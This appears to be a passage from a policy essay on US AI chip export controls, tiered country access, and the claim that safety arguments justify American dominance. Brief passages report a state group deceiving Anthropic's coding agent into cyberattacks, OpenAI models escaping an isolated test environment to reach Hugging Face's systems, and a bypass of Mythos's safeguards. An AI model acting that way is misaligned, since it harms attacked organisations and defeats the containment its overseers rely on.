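| Advantage to US firms | One approval for all of tier two, shared with partners' firms and limited by percentages | No destination licence in the five countries, for US-owned firms only |

An order for 10,000 GB300s would come to 600 million TPP, about three-quarters of a tier-two country's cap for 2025 to 2027. Under the 2025 rule, a French company would have needed no licence for that order, while Polish, Indian, Singaporean and Emirati companies would have drawn on their country's cap unless they had validated status. Now the French, Polish and Indian companies can order without a licence if they have no restricted owner or large restricted tenants, but the Singaporean and Emirati companies need one.

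### Ranking without tiers

The US therefore still ranks countries, but the default has changed. The Diffusion Rule restricted every country except those the US named as close partners, while the new rule restricts only those it names as risks. This removes the grievance of most former tier-two countries. It also better fits the aim of denying chips to China, since Portugal, for example, was never an obvious route for chips to get there.

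In May 2025 the administration complained that the Diffusion Rule damaged relations by "downgrading" countries. Eighteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime" among its own penalties. This downgrading is more defensible because it would follow from something a government had done or failed to do. But BIS did not publish a measure of diversion risk or a test that a country could pass to get off the list. Malaysia was listed even though it had introduced its own export permits.

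The tenant test is the larger improvement on the caps, which had limited Malaysian hospitals as well as ByteDance. The second half of the new rule will be equally well targeted only if BIS quickly approves hospitals' and banks' own purchases, and it is too early to tell whether BIS will do so.

Frontier risk is much less prominent in BIS's 2026 reasons. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the 2025 rule as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors, whoever they were, while giving access to those who accepted safety and security measures. In 2026 BIS again mentioned weapons of mass destruction, along with cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms, but as activities that advanced models could support for the militaries and intelligence services of countries of concern. Its summary and opening statement of reasons do not mention terrorists,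 stolen model weights or careless developers.

The provisions have the same limits. A criminal group that rented 10,000 H100s through a French company would not trigger the tenant test unless the company or the group had ties to an embargoed country. Other laws might apply, but the new rule was not designed to detect such cases. It could still reduce frontier risk indirectly if having fewer Chinese competitors made American developers more cautious. BIS did not make that argument, and it asked nothing of those developers.

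Cooperation on AI safety also counted for no more in the new ranking than in the old one. A month before the rule, Anthropic had agreed with Singapore's government to hold technical exchanges with the country's AI safety and security institutions. On 17 November, when Teo spoke about the chip restrictions, she also described a recent call in which Singapore, Norway and Finland discussed practical steps such as reporting AI safety incidents. Singaporean companies need a licence to order Nvidia's chips for domestic use, while Norwegian and Finnish companies do not.

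## The charge that safety arguments legitimise dominance, and the replies

Some critics object that a policy which cites dangers to everyone should not rank countries by how close they are to Washington. They suspect that talk of safety made an American advantage easier to accept. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. BIS justified the AI Diffusion Rule partly by dangers that all countries share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
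2. It put most of the burden of reducing those dangers on other countries and left American developers free to build more powerful models.
3. The rule would have made other countries depend on American chips, cloud companies and permission.
4. A dominant state keeps its position more easily when other states accept its reasons, and few governments want to argue against safety.

If all this is true, the appeal to safety gave the United States an acceptable reason for its dominance. The argument concerns how that reason helped the United States, so it applies even if the officials who wrote the rule were sincere about safety.

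### Whether safety was the reason people heard

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on AI controls in general that also covers "diffusion frameworks", describes the process as securitization, the term in international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify extraordinary measures. It argues that institutions in rich countries define safety by existential risk and by who is at the frontier, and overlook the surveillance tools that poorer countries already import. Limits on computing power, it says, then become a barrier to local developers, who have to rent AI services from abroad, an outcome the paper calls "enforced technological underdevelopment".

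But many readers of the 2025 rule did not think safety was its purpose. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, an Indian commentary, lists the rule's two stated objectives as American leadership and restricting adversaries. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted a world of AI "haves" and "have nots", divided by their willingness to side with the US against China. The White House had said openly that it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", so it had little need to use safety to hide that aim.

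American law did not require the government to present economic aims as safety concerns either. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) points out that the export-control statute treats economic as well as military strength as part of national security. The charge therefore fits the preamble, where BIS put misuse first, much better than it fits the White House fact sheet.

Defenders can also reply that a risk can be real even when the government citing it has other motives, and the evidence of risk has grown since 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations by telling it that the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions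 succeeded.

A real danger still doesn't justify every measure a government takes in its name. The spies in this case used an American model through its ordinary commercial service. BIS had chosen to leave that kind of access unrestricted, so the rule would not have stopped them.

### Burdens abroad and freedom at home

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the complaint about burdens in general terms. Governments had so far used control over computing power to limit or deny advanced AI to America's adversaries, and the paper found this method even less suited to governing developers at home. In an article about a later American control on AI models, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the US could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

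The obvious reply is that a few frontier sites are easier to secure than many, because security staff and inspectors can watch each one more closely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that chips are a convenient point of control because large numbers of them are detectable, officials can count them, and few companies supply them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, saw good reason for the United States to keep control of the data centres that host the most capable systems.

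However, the ten sites have to be well guarded, because concentrating the best models in them gives thieves fewer but more valuable targets. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, reported that no AI company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, but not a capable state. The rule's security standards did not bind an American developer that kept its weights in the United States and never applied for validated status.

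Theft is not the only danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they think regulators pay too little attention to how developers deploy their models. A cap on Malaysia's chips would not have prevented that failure. Fewer frontier developers might mean fewer such accidents, but the 2025 rule would not have given the remaining developers any new duty to prevent them.

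### What a lead can buy

The best defence of the unequal burdens is that a lead gives American developers time to be cautious. If they are twelve months ahead of China, they can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be nine months ahead. With a lead of only one month, they would fall behind if they ran the same tests, so they would probably skip them. Other countries might therefore be safer if they let the United States keep a large lead.

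Caution uses up the lead. Developers with a twelve-month lead who spend nine months on safety have three left, and a government that wants the largest possible lead will never think it a good time to give any up. Jake Sullivan spoke of preserving and extending the lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) discusses a bill then before Congress that would make companies verify where exported chips were. It describes the policy's aim as slowing China and giving the US "more time to advance domestic AI capabilities". Using the time that way makes the models more powerful, but does not in itself make them safer.

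American developers also compete with each other. A company that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another in San Francisco, and it would lose customers if it paused, however few chips China had. American companies could use a national lead to be more cautious only if they slowed down together, which would probably require a law or a binding agreement.

Belfield had sketched ways to do this before BIS published the rule. Regulators could eventually require developers to make a structured case that their largest training runs were acceptably safe, and to get approval before starting them, as regulators do for nuclear power plants. The US and its allies could also merge their frontier projects into one, at a few heavily secured sites, which would remove much of the race between companies.

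Nothing in the rule committed the United States to use its lead for safety. CSIS counted 19 requirements for universal validated status, and none of them was a safety test. BIS could have waited to raise the ceilings for tier-two companies until the government had tested each generation of models, instead of raising them on fixed dates. That would have given foreign companies some assurance that their wait served a purpose.

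A defender could answer that gaining time is worthwhile even if nobody has promised to use it, because a later government might. This answer has some merit. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, an executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the US government to review frontier models before release. But the president who signed it had abandoned the Diffusion Rule a year earlier, and the framework that followed in August was voluntary. The case for holding other countries back therefore depended on hope about what Americans would do with the time.

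### The comparison with the nuclear treaty

In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, compares the chip tiers with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1968 treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Developing countries contested it because they thought it locked in an existing hierarchy while appearing to be universal law. Kumar thinks they had some justification, and that the 2025 rule did "something structurally similar".

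Supporters of chip controls also use the comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the treaty united powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, and suggests that states could cooperate in the same way to keep AI chips from rogue actors. Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods, because each type of dual-use nuclear equipment on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

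Both sides tend to pass over the fact that the treaty is a bargain, with duties for the nuclear powers as well.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | States choose to join and may withdraw | The US decided alone |
| Test for the top group | Exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | Controls on diversion and a suitable "ecosystem", with no published scores |
| Help for other countries | Members able to do so must help others use nuclear energy peacefully (Article IV) | Limited access to chips, with no duty to help |
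| Duty on the leaders | Negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI) | No duty on the US to test its models, slow down or share the benefits |
| Review | A conference of members every five years | Public comments to BIS, and yearly reviews by US agencies |

The five recognised nuclear powers have kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty badly. None has disarmed, and Kumar points out that international inspectors examine the other members' nuclear programmes without any equivalent check on the existing arsenals. Even so, Article VI gives countries without the bomb a written promise to pursue disarmament, which they can quote at every review conference. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil had no comparable promise from the United States to make AI safer or to share it more widely.

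In the rule's favour, it was much milder than the treaty, which bars Brazil from owning any nuclear weapons. Under the rule, Brazil could have licensed 49,900 H100s, and a validated Brazilian company could have had several times as many. Chips also have far more innocent uses than warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists other limits to the comparison, including that chips give off no radiation to detect and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

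India's nuclear history may explain some of its unease. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and it tested nuclear weapons. Between 2005 and 2008 it still negotiated access to civilian nuclear technology with Washington. When Indian officials asked in 2025 for the same access to AI technology as Britain or Japan, India had already negotiated an exception to one system that ranked countries.

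Researchers have proposed fairer versions for AI. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import large numbers of advanced chips once an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Participating countries would have to regulate their own developers first, and even China would have a route to better access. Belfield admits that critics might still call the agreement arrogant and see an unfair divide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes another proposal, "NPT+", which combines limits on who may have advanced AI with ways of sharing its benefits.

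Kumar concedes that any replacement would also sort countries, and that technologically strong states would have the most say over the criteria. He would accept public criteria that other countries help set, with some procedure for review. His precedent is COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War system of export controls, which gave way in 1996 to the broader Wassenaar Arrangement with published control lists. The concession strengthens his case because he can object to one government ranking countries without binding itself to anything or giving them a way to appeal, and doesn't have to object to ranking itself.

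### Dependence on chips, clouds and permission

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power in a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence". They studied financial messaging and the internet, years before the US had general controls on AI chips. A state that controls the hub of a global network can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The 2025 rule gave the US both powers, since BIS could refuse chips to a company, and could require a validated company to report on every facility and an applicant for national status to name its customers.

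Later writers have applied the theory to AI in general. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) argues that inequality in AI has shifted from who can use it to who can produce it. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on American plans in 2026 warns that a country's ability to train its own frontier models may come to depend on White House approval.

On the other side, CNAS (2023) used semiconductors as an example of how hard it is to weaponise interdependence, especially in supply chains. The point is fair for chipmaking machines, where Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to add their own controls, but less persuasive for finished AI chips. American Action Forum, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that American companies' chips supplied 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 per cent.

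CSIS made the most detailed case about this rule. It expected delays to push data centres in tier two towards American and allied cloud providers, which customers would then find costly to leave because they would have to move their data, retrain staff and rebuild their software. It also thought the requirement to drop Chinese suppliers forced countries to choose a side. CSIS warned that Washington risked turning these countries into "reluctant vassals".

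Supporters could reply that most countries would never have reached the caps. This is surely true of the poorest countries. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access. Shortages of money and infrastructure held back AI there long before BIS acted, so "enforced technological underdevelopment" is the wrong description. The phrase is more accurate for Malaysia or India, where investors had the money and the plans.

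CSIS's distinction between being unlikely to win and being forbidden to try applies even to countries far below the cap. No one tells American children that they cannot be president, it observed, though almost none of them will be. It added that "empire operates on the same principle", meaning that people put up with empire while its benefits seem within reach. The comparison slightly overstates the ban, since a validated company could ask BIS for permission to train a frontier model. It is also advice on how to run an empire well, since CSIS wanted the US to keep control of the world's AI infrastructure and proposed a "Tier 2A" with clear conditions for promotion.

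Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, also accepted American leverage. He found the controls of 2022 to 2024 understandable, and suggested that Washington could ask for safety cooperation, data or lower tariffs in exchange for computing power. But he objected that the new rule covered about 150 countries and nearly three-quarters of the world's people without enough justification. He feared that governments left out of American AI would give safety a lower priority.

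### Published terms and sudden orders

Defenders of the rule could also argue that published terms are fairer than private deals. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected separate negotiations to lead either to lopsided deals or to a logjam that accidentally stopped exports. The concern about deal-making seems reasonable given the Gulf agreements that followed, which included promises of investment in the United States.

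An episode in 2026 strengthened the case for published terms. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, reportedly because someone had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Commerce published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Two weeks later Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and international access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

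The French president warned that Europeans could not build on models that might disappear overnight, although France had been in the rule's top tier. The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). So allies were again negotiating over how far Washington trusted them, but this time there was no published list.

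The defence has a limit, because BIS could legally have sent the June letter even if the Diffusion Rule had been in force. Published terms give a buyer some protection only if the government also binds itself to follow them, and BIS kept wide discretion in 2025.

In one respect, the June order fits the critics' argument better than the rule does. It divided users by nationality, even though an American criminal could misuse a model with broken safeguards as easily as a Belgian criminal could. The order took this form because BIS's powers cover exports. For the same reason, a government that relies on export controls for safety will keep treating foreigners as the danger.

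### Who accepted the reason

The charge of hegemony requires that other countries not only depend on the dominant state but also accept its reasons, at least in part, and there is little sign that they did. Polish and EU officials argued about trust and the single market, and Indian officials bargained over access. Hardly any official accepted a lower tier because AI was dangerous. The claim that safety arguments won consent abroad therefore fails for this rule, though governments had only four months to respond before the US abandoned it.

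Safety arguments may have done more to win support inside the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the camp that wanted to sell chips on conditions included both promoters of international AI safety standards and traditional foreign-policy officials looking for influence. Members of most coalitions have different aims, and nobody in this one needed to deceive anyone. But the safety advocates got much less of what they wanted than the foreign-policy officials did.

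The Trump administration's experience also suggests that the safety argument had little effect on foreign reactions. In May 2025 the administration dropped most of its talk about dangerous AI but kept talking about dominance. Allied protests died down because the caps had gone. A Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, complained of "hegemonic thinking", but the complaint was about the guidance on Huawei's chips that BIS issued along with the rescission. Foreign governments seem to have cared more about what Washington let them buy than about the reasons it gave.

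### The "Third Way" and what countries did

CSIS forecast a "Third Way" for tier-two countries, rejecting the common assumption that they would either seek promotion or drift towards China. It expected a group of them to build their own chips, software and models, which would be behind the frontier but good enough for most uses. They might pool their computing power across regions and design specialised chips together, perhaps using RISC-V, a standard open to any chip designer. Brookings also expected countries to build computing systems without American chips. Muzikarova (2025) thought that Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China if they could not rely on the United States.

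Nobody can test these forecasts properly, because BIS never enforced the caps. A Polish company that stayed with Nvidia after May 2025 may have done so simply because it was allowed to, and a country that turned to Chinese technology may have wanted a lower price. Events in 2025 and 2026 mainly show which alternatives were practical.

Very few buyers outside China switched to Chinese chips. The chips were scarce even in China, and Huawei's share of world capacity was still small at the end of 2025. The Gulf states, which had the money to experiment, chose Nvidia chips.

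Chinese models spread much faster. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release, according to the Carnegie Endowment, though downloads show curiosity more than dependence. Better evidence of lasting use comes from Rafal Rohozinski of the Canadian research institute CIGI, who describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. In June 2026 Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China was repeating its "Huawei strategy" by offering models, and often the infrastructure, free or at much lower cost (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

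Rohozinski argues in *Sovereignty by Download* that each tightening of American chip controls strengthens the case for DeepSeek. That may describe how governments feel, but Chinese models spread while most countries could buy as many American chips as they liked. Price and openness explain more of that spread than chip controls do, though distrust probably helped too. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote after the June 2026 order that European and Asian customers were looking for "less erratic" suppliers, and that no country can suddenly ban a model people have already downloaded.

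Under the rule, tier-two countries could still have used these models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, these take up 1.4 trillion bytes, about the memory of 18 H100s. A single buyer could have run dozens of copies on its licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s. The caps would mostly have stopped these countries from training competitors to Kimi, leaving them to choose between American and Chinese models.

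Several tier-two countries did start their own projects, but most were national and ran on American hardware. Switzerland released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens using Nvidia chips in the national supercomputer, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the rule's threshold for model weights. Apertus is close to the modest model CSIS had in mind, but it was not trained on independent chips. India has its own model programme, BharatGen, and Saudi Arabia's Humain is one of Nvidia's large customers. The EU's planned gigafactories are a shared project, but the EU has promised to buy American chips.

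No bloc of tier-two countries with its own chips had appeared by late 2026. Tran's theory in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) fits the record better. It holds that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments and align selectively to keep access to both sides. A company in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model on American chips does much the same.

It is too early to rule out the Third Way altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the US once degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites and later kept the power to deny it in a crisis. European governments, though US allies, paid for their own system, Galileo, which they agreed to build in 2002 and which began service in December 2016. A chip project that started in 2025 and took as long would deliver around 2040. Galileo's engineers had a fairly steady target, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model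 has been growing two- to three-and-a-half-fold every year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries to secure the means to run models domestically rather than try to match the leaders in training them.
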